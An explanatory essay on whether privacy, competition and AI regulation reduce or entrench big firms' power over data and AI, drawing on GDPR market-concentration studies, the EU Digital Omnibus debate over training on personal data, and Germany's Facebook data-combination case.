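# Whether regulation reduces or entrenches the concentration of power behind data-driven AI

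## The case for regulating data power and the case that regulation protects the powerful

Most AI systems now in use learn from examples. A translation system learns from texts that people have already translated, and a credit-scoring system learns from past loans that borrowers did or did not repay. Building such a system takes data, computing power and people who know how to combine them, and a few companies and states have most of all three. This creates a power asymmetry, a lasting gap between those who control data, models and computing power and those who depend on or are subject to them. Governments have used privacy law and competition law to address this gap, and more recently laws written for AI.

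Scholars and campaigners disagree about what those laws achieve. Some hold that only binding rules can restrain companies of this size. Others hold that rules tend to protect the companies they bind, because large firms help draft them and can afford to comply. On that view, regulation often leads to entrenchment, meaning that it makes an existing power asymmetry larger or harder to reverse.

### How data turns into power

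The usual explanation is a feedback loop. A product with more users yields more data about what people want, which the company uses to improve the product and attract still more users. *AI and the Economy* (2026), an overview of the economic research, describes the likely result as a winner-take-most market. It also notes that small businesses can now rent capable AI tools cheaply through the cloud, which counteracts this tendency.

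When someone asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord, finds the draft too stiff and asks for a friendlier one, the developer can learn from the exchange where the model fell short and train the next model on it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) examines the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Google and Meta also disclosed that they might draw on data from their other services. By some estimates the six held nearly 90% of the American chatbot market, so the default covered most of the country's chatbot use. This is data hoarding, which means collecting, combining and keeping data on a scale that rivals and the public cannot match or inspect.

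The strength of the loop remains an open question. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright accept that it exists but deny that it guarantees a lasting barrier to rivals. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu calls the belief that customer data gives an unbeatable edge "usually wrong". *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) presents a formal model that separates learning across users from learning within one user's history. Learning across users means that a chatbot that has seen millions of letters writes better letters for everybody. If it also remembers one person's style, it improves further for that person alone, who then has a reason not to switch. The model's results depend a good deal on the shape of the learning curve. If the ten-millionth letter barely improves the system, a rival with a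 tenth of the users is nearly as good.

Data also goes stale. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a firm's stock of useful data as growing with use and shrinking with age. A simple version of that idea is:

next period's stock = (1 − μ) × current stock + η × use

Here η is the rate at which the firm turns raw logs into training material, and μ is the share of the old stock that loses its value each period. If a newcomer wins as much use as the incumbent, the company already dominant in the market, the gap between their stocks shrinks by the fraction μ every period. After three years, an eighth of the gap is left if half the data goes stale each year, and nearly three quarters is left if only a tenth does. The hard part for the newcomer is winning equal use in the first place. The full model has a threshold for the strength of the loop that separates a stable oligopoly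 of only a handful of firms from a market that one firm takes entirely.

Data is of little use to AI developers without chips to train models on. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Owning chips and building the best models are separate but overlapping businesses. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. That leaves plenty of capacity for other firms, many of which must rent it from the five owners.

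Secrecy helps a company keep its position once it has one, and it disadvantages the people its systems judge as well as its rivals. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a loan. European law forbids a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms women, even unintentionally, unless the bank can justify it objectively. But the applicant must first show that the harm is disproportionate. She knows only about her own refusal, and trade secrecy may keep her from seeing the bank's records of other decisions, leaving her unable to use the law.

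### The argument for binding law

In the late 2010s many companies responded to public worry about AI with voluntary principles, which are commitments to fair or ethical AI that no authority can enforce. Critics object to the lack of enforcement and to vague terms such as "fairness", which can cover almost any system. The best-known version of this criticism is Ben Wagner's 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, which argues that companies offer ethics as a substitute for law. Critics call this ethics washing. Myers West, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, adds that without coordinated regulation companies have created their own forums for setting standards, which have become the de facto centre of industry governance.

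*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how well voluntary openness lasts. It scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and the average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that drop may come from changes to the index, which used different indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues attribute this spread to how much each company cares about transparency, in the absence of any general pressure. Training data and training compute, the resources from which these companies draw their power, were among the topics they disclosed least about.

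Another criticism applies even to companies that sincerely want to make their systems fair. Engineers can "debias" a system by adjusting its data or outputs to make results more equal between groups. In *Beyond Debiasing*, a study that the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) commissioned but did not adopt as its own position, Balayn and Gürses argue that this concentrates power in the provider. Fairness has several statistical definitions, and one model generally cannot satisfy them all. A bank, for example, may have to choose between approving equal shares of men and women and making equally few mistakes about each. With debiasing, the bank or its supplier makes that choice, and so decides what counts as discrimination and when it has done enough. The company may also need to collect more sensitive data to check the results, and it still owns the data and the model afterwards.

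Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher, argued in a 2020 commentary in *Nature* that people should ask how an AI system shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. A face-recognition system that worked equally well on every skin colour would pass a fairness test, but it would still give the police force that ran it more power over the people being watched.

Advocates of law conclude that someone outside the company must be able to demand its records, fine it, or ban a use. But Balayn and Gürses were criticizing European Union policy documents, not corporate pledges. A statute that only orders companies to debias their systems would leave them with the same discretion.

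### Why one person's consent cannot settle the matter

Much existing data law works by letting individuals agree to or refuse the use of their data, see their records and have them erased. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that this approach overlooks why companies want data, which is to learn about groups so that they can act on anyone who shares a group's features.

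Viljoen bases an example on a real programme in which the FBI gave companies and universities photographs of prisoners' tattoos so that they could develop recognition software. In the example, a company sells the police a tool for spotting gang tattoos. Adam's tattoo is in the database because the prison photographed it. Ben has the same tattoo, and the police detain him because of the match. In this version, Adam would probably use a right to refuse, and both men would benefit.

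In a variation on this example, Adam has left his gang and regrets having joined. He posts his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang mark, hoping to help identify other members. The company then buys the website. Adam consented, and the police use the picture as he intended, but Ben is in the same trouble as before, and strengthening Adam's rights would not help him. Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the one between Adam and Ben horizontal. Data law deals mostly with vertical relations, while much of the commercial value and much of the harm arise from horizontal ones.

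Genetic testing is a plainer example. Viljoen uses it in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* to argue that one person cannot consent for another. A customer who sends off a saliva sample discloses facts about parents, siblings and cousins who did not consent. The Cambridge Analytica affair involved the same problem on a larger scale. About 270,000 people downloaded an app, and through their social networks the firm obtained the profiles of some 87 million Facebook users, more than 300 for each person who downloaded it.

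Viljoen proposes letting democratic institutions decide what data a company may collect and for what purpose. The argument that consent fails seems hard to escape to methodical critics who consider the second version of Ben's case. But the proposal also assumes that a public body with these powers would use them for people like Ben, which sceptics of regulation dispute.

### The argument that regulation protects incumbents

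The simplest argument that regulation protects powerful firms is that fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a law requires every firm that trains AI models to keep technical records, employ a compliance officer and pay for a yearly audit, at a cost of €1 million whatever the firm's size. A firm with revenue of €5 million would spend 20% of it on compliance, and if its profit margin had been 10%, its €500,000 profit would become a €500,000 loss. A firm with revenue of €50 billion would spend 0.002%.

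Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who allows that the rules in question may do good on balance. Proving to the American drug regulator that a medicine is safe and effective costs a great deal, which established firms can bear more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 imposed heavy administrative costs too, and many smaller banks left the market. (American banks had been merging and closing for decades before 2010, so the law cannot explain all of those exits.)

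The damage could compound in a market with a data feedback loop, because when a firm leaves the market, its users and their future data go to the firms that remain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is the best-studied test of this. But the argument applies only to costs that do not grow with the firm. Lawmakers can exempt small companies or write duties that bind only the largest, and such rules burden large firms more than small ones.

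The second part of the case concerns who shapes the rules. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. The standard term for a regulated industry shaping a rule or regulator for its own benefit is now "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase.

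A rule that moves a few euros from each of millions of consumers to a dozen companies gives each company a strong reason to lobby for it and each consumer little reason to oppose it. Stigler also took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones, so only the companies lobby (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler also explained that an industry would often rather have rules than money because a cash subsidy attracts new firms to share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. The American aviation regulator had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Railways used state weight limits against their new competitors, lorries. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. By this reasoning,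 a licence to train large AI models could be worth more to a company that already has one than any grant.

A later essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article and points to the words "as a rule". Stigler's own figures also include a case in which regulation favoured small firms. When the American government rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler reasoned that small firms count for more in politics than in the market because politicians respond to them too. An industry can therefore capture a regulator at the public's expense without its biggest company gaining an advantage over its rivals, so a claim that AI rules favour incumbents needs its own evidence.

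Evidence of corporate lobbying does not by itself show that regulation protects the powerful, because companies also lobby against rules that would hurt them, and sometimes lose. Pavel (2022), in *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, writes that "immense corporate lobbying" shaped the GDPR and that large companies have legal means to stall its enforcement. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, argues that concentration makes firms easier for a state to watch because there are fewer of them, but leaves the state more open to capture. It also holds that private power in AI is more contested than policy debate assumes. Independent confirmation of this last claim would be useful because Amazon and Microsoft supported the project or gave it input, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility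 for the contents.

The third sceptical argument is that states that legislate first tend to export their rules, a pattern known in the European case as the Brussels effect. Pavel counts around 145 countries with some form of data privacy law, many of them following the GDPR or the Council of Europe's data protection convention. A multinational that has already paid to comply in Europe can reuse the work when a similar law appears elsewhere, while a local firm has to start from nothing. The importing country also adopts definitions and priorities it had little part in choosing. But it gains a regulator with legal powers over foreign companies, which it may not have had before.

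### Law as a source of data power

Two American legal scholars, Julie Cohen and Amy Kapczynski, argue that law was there from the start and that the data companies owe much of their position to it. They reject the view, which both camps tend to hold, that the market exists first and law arrives later. *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, Kapczynski's 2020 review of Cohen's book *Between Truth and Power*, describes how law contributed to the companies' position.

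Nobody formally owns data in the United States, where copyright does not cover facts and protects databases only narrowly, but companies get something close to ownership through trade secrecy and contracts. In 1939 the standard American definition of a trade secret required continuous use in a business. By 1979 a model statute had dropped that condition and protected almost any information that is valuable because others do not know it, and in 2016 Congress created a federal trade secrets law. Courts also came to accept contracts that users sign by clicking a button, which let platforms deny users control over their data and forbid research into how the platforms work.

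Kapczynski uses a medical case to examine who may take data in the first place. Doctors in California turned cells from a leukaemia patient, John Moore, into a patented cell line without telling him. In 1990 the state's highest court refused to treat the cells as his property, reasoning that his claim would threaten the incentive to do medical research. The decision let the doctors appropriate something valuable and denied Moore a share. On this view, a rule that lets the first to arrive keep what they gather is as much a rule of law as a property right would be.

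In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a government that publishes them may owe compensation. A federal appeals court later relied on that decision to strike down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state what was in their cigarettes and allowed the state to publish it. Kapczynski, going further than Cohen, calls this "encasement", meaning that the law builds private power and then shields it from voters. In *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, Kapczynski (2022) sees trade secrecy on a "collision course with our democracy". An American law that made AI developers publish their training data would probably be challenged on the same ground.

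If this is right, a parliament that declines to regulate AI leaves trade secrecy, click-through contracts and free collection of data in force, so its choice is between kinds of law. Cohen's *Introduction*, an essay on information platforms, describes legal institutions as arenas in which interested parties struggle over what counts as normal activity and what counts as harm. A Stiglerian would recognise that description but distrust new rules, while Cohen and Kapczynski would answer that repealing them leaves the incumbents' own legal protections standing. Their account is weaker on how much of the companies' power comes from law. Kapczynski grants that the companies begin with a technical advantage, and a newcomer would still need chips if trade secrecy were abolished.

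### Four tests for a rule

A German competition order, an American deletion order and a Kenyan data protection ruling have little in common as law, but asking the same four questions about each makes them comparable. A rule can do well on some questions and badly on others, so each case needs all four answers.

One way to judge whether a rule reduces concentration is to look at who holds the data or model afterwards. A rule can make a company share data, separate it, delete it, or keep it under new conditions. If the incumbent keeps the same data and model and only adds compliance documents, the feedback loop continues.

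The cost of a rule should be measured as a share of revenue, for small firms as well as large ones. It includes costs that companies pass on to customers and costs that fall on firms in countries that had no say in the rule.

Statutes often use words like "appropriate" and "reasonable", which a regulator, a court, a private standards body or the company itself must then turn into instructions that an engineer can follow. Capture is easiest at this stage because few outsiders follow the work.

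A rule's effect depends partly on who can enforce it and against whom. A right means little to a loan applicant who cannot see the pattern of refusals, or to someone like Ben, whose data was never involved. Enforcement also depends on whether an authority has the staff, access to records and legal reach to act against a company many times its size and often based in another country.

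## Europe's data protection law and its effect on competition

EU legislators passed the GDPR in April 2016 to strengthen privacy and make its enforcement more uniform across Europe. Competition between companies was not their main concern, but the law restricts how companies may gather, reuse and share personal data. It took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018, which gave economists a clear date for before-and-after comparisons. Companies based outside the EU must also follow it if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

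### What the rules mean for training a model

Suppose a chatbot company has kept a user's letter to her landlord and wants to use it to train its next model. The letter contains the names and addresses of both people and mentions that damp in the flat has made her asthma worse.

The company first needs a lawful basis, which is one of six reasons the GDPR accepts for using personal data. Legal obligations, public tasks and emergencies have little to do with training. A contract with the user might cover writing the letter, but she did not ask the company to train a new model. That leaves consent, which requires her to opt in, and "legitimate interest", which requires no permission. To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The company could ask the user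 for consent, but it has no contact with the landlord, whose details are also in the letter, or with most people named in text copied from the web. Developers therefore tend to prefer legitimate interest.

Purpose limitation means that a company must say why it is collecting data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. If a user gives a chatbot her details to get a letter written, the company must show that training on them is compatible with that purpose or find a separate justification. This rule matters most for old archives, because few social networks told people in 2010 that their posts would be used to train a language model. A company collecting new chats can announce that purpose in advance.

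Data minimisation limits a company to the personal data its purpose requires. A shop needs a delivery address but usually not a date of birth. The rule is harder to apply to AI training because a developer can nearly always argue that more text makes a better model. A regulator can still ask whether the developer could have removed the names or skipped a website full of private details. The rule does not cap the total, so a company with many purposes may lawfully hold a great deal of data.

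The GDPR is stricter about data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and some other sensitive subjects, and forbids its use unless an exception applies. A mention of someone's asthma in a letter is therefore a problem even if the rest of the letter is not. Anyone who copies large parts of the web will collect such details without meaning to. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, points out that a strict reading of the rule would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

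The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maximum under the earlier national laws ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. A company with revenue of €50 billion can now be fined up to €2 billion. A company with revenue of €5 million could in theory be fined €20 million, four times its revenue. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so the small company is very unlikely to be fined that much, but its owners have more reason to be afraid. A fine by itself also leaves the company with its data and model.

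### What happened to web technology vendors

The best evidence on competition comes from the market for web technology. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertisements, count visitors, host video or add social media buttons. When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts these vendors and often sends them an identifier stored in a cookie, a small file on the visitor's device. The GDPR treats such identifiers as personal data. Researchers can record these contacts, so this is one of the few markets where outsiders can watch data pass between companies.

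Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They visited each site repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France. In the week after enforcement of the law began, websites' use of vendors fell by 15%, and market concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market, rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and from the growing shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

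By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration in the market as a whole had both returned to roughly their original levels. But the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators had examined most closely.

Peukert and colleagues used a larger sample of more than 110,000 websites and a longer period, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. They too found that websites cut back on vendors. All the vendors lost business, but Google, the largest, lost relatively less and gained market share, notably in advertising and analytics. Even non-EU websites with non-EU audiences, which the law does not bind, used fewer vendors. This study collected its data as a user in the United States and the earlier one as a user in Europe, and both reached the same main result.

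The second study gives some reason to doubt that the effect faded completely. Peukert and colleagues separated the sudden drop from the underlying trend and found that websites' use of outside services fell at once, then kept growing at its old pace. Use of third-party cookies stayed lower. The recovery that Johnson and colleagues recorded by December may therefore be partly ordinary growth in a market that had been growing for decades. An earlier version of their paper, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), stresses the short-run figures for a similar reason: the law's effect is harder to separate from everything else that changed over a longer period.

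### How a company can lose customers and gain market share

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage market share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. The index can rise even while every vendor loses customers, as a hypothetical market with four vendors shows.

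| Vendor | Customers before | Customers after | Loss | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 | 4% | 50% | 56.5% |
| B | 20 | 18 | 10% | 20% | 21.2% |
| C | 15 | 10 | 33% | 15% | 11.8% |
| D | 15 | 9 | 40% | 15% | 10.6% |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The index rises by 16%, from 50² + 20² + 15² + 15² = 3,350 before the law to about 3,888 afterwards. The increase comes mainly from the growth in A's share, because squaring gives the largest vendor most of the weight.

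Vendor A now receives data from 48 websites instead of 50, so it knows slightly less about the public. Vendor D receives data from 40% fewer websites, so it has less to improve its product with. From this table, a privacy regulator could call the law a modest success, while a competition regulator would see a stronger leader and weaker rivals. Both would be right, and much of the argument over whether the GDPR "helped Google" comes from confusing the law's effect on privacy with its effect on competition.

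### Why the largest vendors lost less

Before the GDPR, some economists expected consent to favour big companies, because people are more willing to consent when they know the company. Johnson and colleagues tested this and found that the websites themselves were choosing the big companies, since concentration did not depend on whether a website asked its visitors for consent.

The GDPR gave websites good reason to be selective about vendors. A website must tell users when it passes their data to a vendor, must make sure the vendor follows the law, and may share liability if the vendor does not. A site owner who wants to drop two vendors out of ten will probably keep the ones with the best product or the ones the owner most trusts to comply with the law, and Google tends to fit both descriptions. The data don't show which motive drove the choice, which matters because only the second results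 from the law.

Johnson and colleagues also built a model of the website's decision. In simplified form it is:

expected profit = (1 − φ − 0.04α) × revenue − payments to vendors

Here φ is the cost of goods sold as a share of revenue, which is about zero for a news site, and α is the owner's estimate of the chance that the site breaks the rules and a regulator fines it. An owner who puts that chance at one in four acts as if there were a 1% tax on revenue. Every vendor is then worth a little less to the site, and the vendors with the highest costs drop out first because they have the least room to cut their prices. In this version, concentration rises with α even if small vendors protect privacy as well as large ones do.

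The argument that fixed compliance costs burden small firms more is harder to test here because neither study measured vendors' compliance spending. The timing counts against these costs as the main cause. A small vendor that could not afford a compliance officer in May probably still could not afford one in December, yet total vendor use had recovered by then.

Costs may have mattered more for the websites. Peukert and colleagues found the largest changes among less popular sites, which are less likely to have lawyers. Johnson and colleagues found deeper cuts among sites with more traffic, more advertisements and richer users. Their model predicts this because a fine based on revenue costs those sites more. These findings appear to conflict, but the first sample extends much further down the popularity rankings than the second. Small sites may have cut back because they were unsure of the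 law, and large ones because they had more to lose.

Weak enforcement is the best explanation for why the effect faded. No EU regulator fined anyone over website vendors in 2018. In a survey by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, 21 of 30 authorities reported too few staff, too little money or inadequate technical resources. Each member state funds its own authority, and websites' cuts in vendors lasted longer where companies rated the local regulator as strict. This evidence is consistent with website owners dropping vendors in May because they feared enforcement, then returning to them when they saw none.

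In the model, a greater fear of fines makes the market more concentrated, so weak enforcement does not explain why concentration rose in the first place. Widespread fines against ordinary websites would therefore send even more of their business to Google. Fining a dominant vendor for its own conduct could affect competition differently, but the large fines against the biggest technology companies came later, so neither study could measure their effect.

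### What this can say about AI

The closest parallel in AI is a business choosing a supplier. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patient records is responsible for those records, much as a website is responsible for its visitors' data. Many such customers will probably choose a large supplier for the same defensive reasons, however good a smaller supplier's model is.

The parallel is weaker for training. The 2018 figures cover data that passed from one company to another, whereas a company with its own search engine or social network already has its users' data. (How far it may combine data from its different services became a separate dispute, most famously over Facebook.) A law that makes sharing riskier therefore favours companies large enough not to need shared data. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about advertising, and it probably applies more strongly to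 AI developers that are also platforms.

Vendor counts also do not measure prices, the amount of data transferred, or the number of companies that the law deterred people from founding. Johnson and colleagues cite research linking the GDPR to lower venture capital investment in European technology firms. That research is more relevant to AI start-ups than the vendor data is. But AI also requires chips, which a privacy law does not regulate. The American chatbot market became highly concentrated without any federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the law cannot be the main reason that a handful of companies lead in AI.

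### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part that postpones duties under the AI Act has already become law, while the part on data is still under negotiation. The data proposal included a new GDPR article, 88c, that would have recognised legitimate interest as a basis for processing personal data to develop and operate AI.

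Developers would still have had to show that they needed the data and that their interest outweighed the rights of the people concerned. According to *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, they would also have had to minimise data when choosing sources and during training and testing, stop the model from disclosing personal data it had retained, tell people more about how their data was used, and give them an unconditional right to object. That right would have been new, because under the GDPR's ordinary right to object, people must give reasons based on their own situation, and a company with compelling grounds can refuse.

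Many AI companies already rely on legitimate interest, but how safe this is remains disputed. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB left much to the discretion of national authorities. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that legislators should settle the questions the opinion avoided, and criticises the wider habit of leaving important definitions to the regulators who enforce them. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) likewise counts Article 88c as a gain, because legal uncertainty has held back European AI development.

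If that is correct, there is a reasonable argument that the clause would help competition. Clear permission would help a company with twelve employees more than it would help Google, because the small company cannot pay for years of litigation over what "legitimate" means and Google can.

The privacy group EDRi (2026) accepts that legitimate interest can be a proper basis for processing data if companies apply the test correctly, but warns that Article 88c might create a presumption that extensive reuse of data is legal. That would weaken purpose limitation and leave consent with little role. According to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR is supposed to apply equally to all technologies, and Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real people's data.

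The objectors seemed to have won by the spring. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, rejected the article in a draft on 15 April. Under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, the news service Agence Europe (2026) noted that this went further than the EU's data protection bodies, which had accepted the idea in February provided there were safeguards.

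A draft of 21 May, under the Cypriot presidency, still left out the article but restored much of its wording in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide a court but is not binding. That draft also dropped the unconditional right to object. As Barczentewicz observes, developers had lost their clear legal basis, and the public had lost the stronger right it was supposed to get in return.

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and in September a leaked Irish draft brought the clause back as Article 88bis. Teachers' unions were among those who protested (ETUCE, *Students are not for Data Mining*, 2026). On 7 October the member states' ambassadors failed to agree, but they approved a revised text two weeks later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

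KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German guide to the text, explains that companies could process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test and the ordinary right to object would remain. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

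The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the agreement a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data in AI automatically lawful, and that the safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. The complaint about safeguards is fair, because the Council restored the permission in the Commission's proposal but not the unconditional right to object that came with it. "Automatically" looks like an overstatement, since the legal basis that the article invokes includes the balancing test. EDRi has a milder and more persuasive worry, that a regulator will find it harder to rule against a company's training when the statute itself names AI training as something a legitimate interest can support.

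Some also suspect regulatory capture. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) describes a Google reception in honour of the Irish presidency, with protesters across the street, and noyb points out that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. The clause returned during Ireland's presidency, but a presidency cannot pass a text alone, and Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark had all been pressing for further changes to the package.

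noyb lists Germany as a supporter, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it voted against the final text with Austria and Estonia. Germany was hardly seeking stricter privacy, since it had proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether, and its main complaint about the October text was that it protected trade secrets too weakly.

### Who would gain from the change

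noyb's competition argument is that the clause mainly benefits companies that have already collected huge amounts of data, because most European firms have neither the data nor the money to compete with them. How far this holds depends on the data in question. Any developer with enough computing power can copy public web pages, so clearer permission to train on them would help newcomers as well as incumbents. Private messages, photographs and search histories are available only to the company that collected them. Permission to reuse those would add to a lead that a newcomer has no way of matching. The Council's text, as both noyb and KIberblick describe it, covers both kinds of data.

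Data become less useful as they age, so the old archives are probably less valuable than noyb suggests, but the incumbents also keep getting new data from their users.

Another part of the same text, a proposed Article 25a, could work in the opposite direction. Pseudonymised data, in which a code or false name replaces the real one, would no longer count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. A small developer could then buy training data with less legal risk, for example from a chain of clinics. This would ease the kind of sharing between companies that shrank in 2018. The largest developers could buy the same data, and the patients would lose some protection in either case.

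None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. Of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while the centre-right Aura Salla wants real deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies without it. By early October they had more than 1,500 amendments to work through. In the meantime, a company that trains on Europeans' personal data must defend its claim of legitimate interest under the existing GDPR before national authorities that may disagree with one another.

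## Limits on combining personal data, from Germany's Facebook case to the Digital Markets Act

A law that makes companies wary of sharing data with one another has little effect on a company that collects all its data itself. By 2019 Facebook, now Meta, owned Instagram and WhatsApp, and German websites and apps contained millions of its "Like" buttons and similar tools. Germany's competition authority tried to make the company keep the data from these sources separate. The EU later turned the idea into a general rule for the largest platforms.

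### The German order of 2019

If a woman in Hamburg read about asthma in 2018 on a website with a Like button, her browser contacted Facebook as soon as the page loaded, even if she never clicked the button, and Facebook could add the visit to her account. Some websites with no Facebook symbol also sent it data, because their owners used its analytics service. Anyone who wanted a Facebook account had to accept this data collection.

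The Bundeskartellamt (2019), the German authority, ruled on 6 February 2019 that these terms were an abuse of a dominant position. It calculated that Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of social networks in Germany. That figure leaves out YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter, which the authority considered to offer only part of what a social network does. It expected the group's share to remain very high even with them included.

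German law allows a company to be dominant but not to abuse its position. The classic way to abuse customers is to charge an excessive price, which is hard to allege against a free service. The Bundeskartellamt relied instead on German case law that treats unfair contract terms as a similar abuse, and it used the GDPR to judge whether the terms were unfair. Users had ticked a box to accept them, but the authority did not regard this as voluntary consent, since the only alternative was to stay off Facebook. It also argued that the practice held back rivals, which could not gather data on the same scale.

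The order let Facebook use data about what people did on Facebook itself, and let Instagram and WhatsApp keep collecting data for their own purposes. But Facebook could link data from those services, or from other companies' websites, to a person's Facebook account only with that person's consent, and it could not deny access to anyone who refused. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, called this an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data. In an ordinary divestiture a company sells part of its business, but here the data stayed within the group and no competitor received any.

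### The EU court's answer and the end of the case

Facebook appealed within a week. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the order in August 2019, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in June 2020. In March 2021, the Düsseldorf court asked the EU's highest court whether a competition authority may apply privacy law.

In *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt*, decided on 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a competition authority may find that a company has breached the GDPR where it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. Such a breach can be a "vital clue" that a dominant company is not competing by normal means. However, the competition authority must consult the data protection authorities and cannot depart from a decision they have already made. Under the GDPR, the data protection regulator in the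 country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, which for Meta means Ireland's regulator. The judgment confirmed that a competition authority in another country could act too.

The court also ruled that a contract with users would justify merging the data only if Meta could not provide the service otherwise. Personalised advertising was not a sufficient legitimate interest, because users of a free network cannot reasonably expect the operator to process their data for advertising without their consent. The court found it "doubtful" that improving the product could justify processing on this scale, but left the final assessment to the German judges.

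A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance weighs against finding that people agreed freely, and the company must prove that they did. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, reads this as allowing dominant networks to offer a paid version to people who refuse. Meta introduced one four months after the judgment.

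The German courts never gave a final judgment on the 2019 order. On 10 October 2024, Meta withdrew its appeal and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case. Its *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) lists the changes the authority had negotiated in the meantime. Meta had built an Accounts Centre, where people choose whether to connect Facebook and Instagram, and a cookie setting that keeps data from other companies' websites separate. People who refuse to have this data combined can still use their Facebook login on other sites, which they could not do before. Meta still combines some data for security for a limited period, whatever users choose.

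The authority considered this package good enough to close the case, but did not claim that it removed every concern. It pointed out that other authorities, above all the European Commission, now had tools of their own.

### How the Digital Markets Act turned the order into a rule

The Bundeskartellamt had to define a market and prove both dominance and abuse before it could order anything. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, skips those steps for gatekeepers, which are large platform companies that the Commission designates and the DMA places under special duties. It covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not listed as a separate kind of service.

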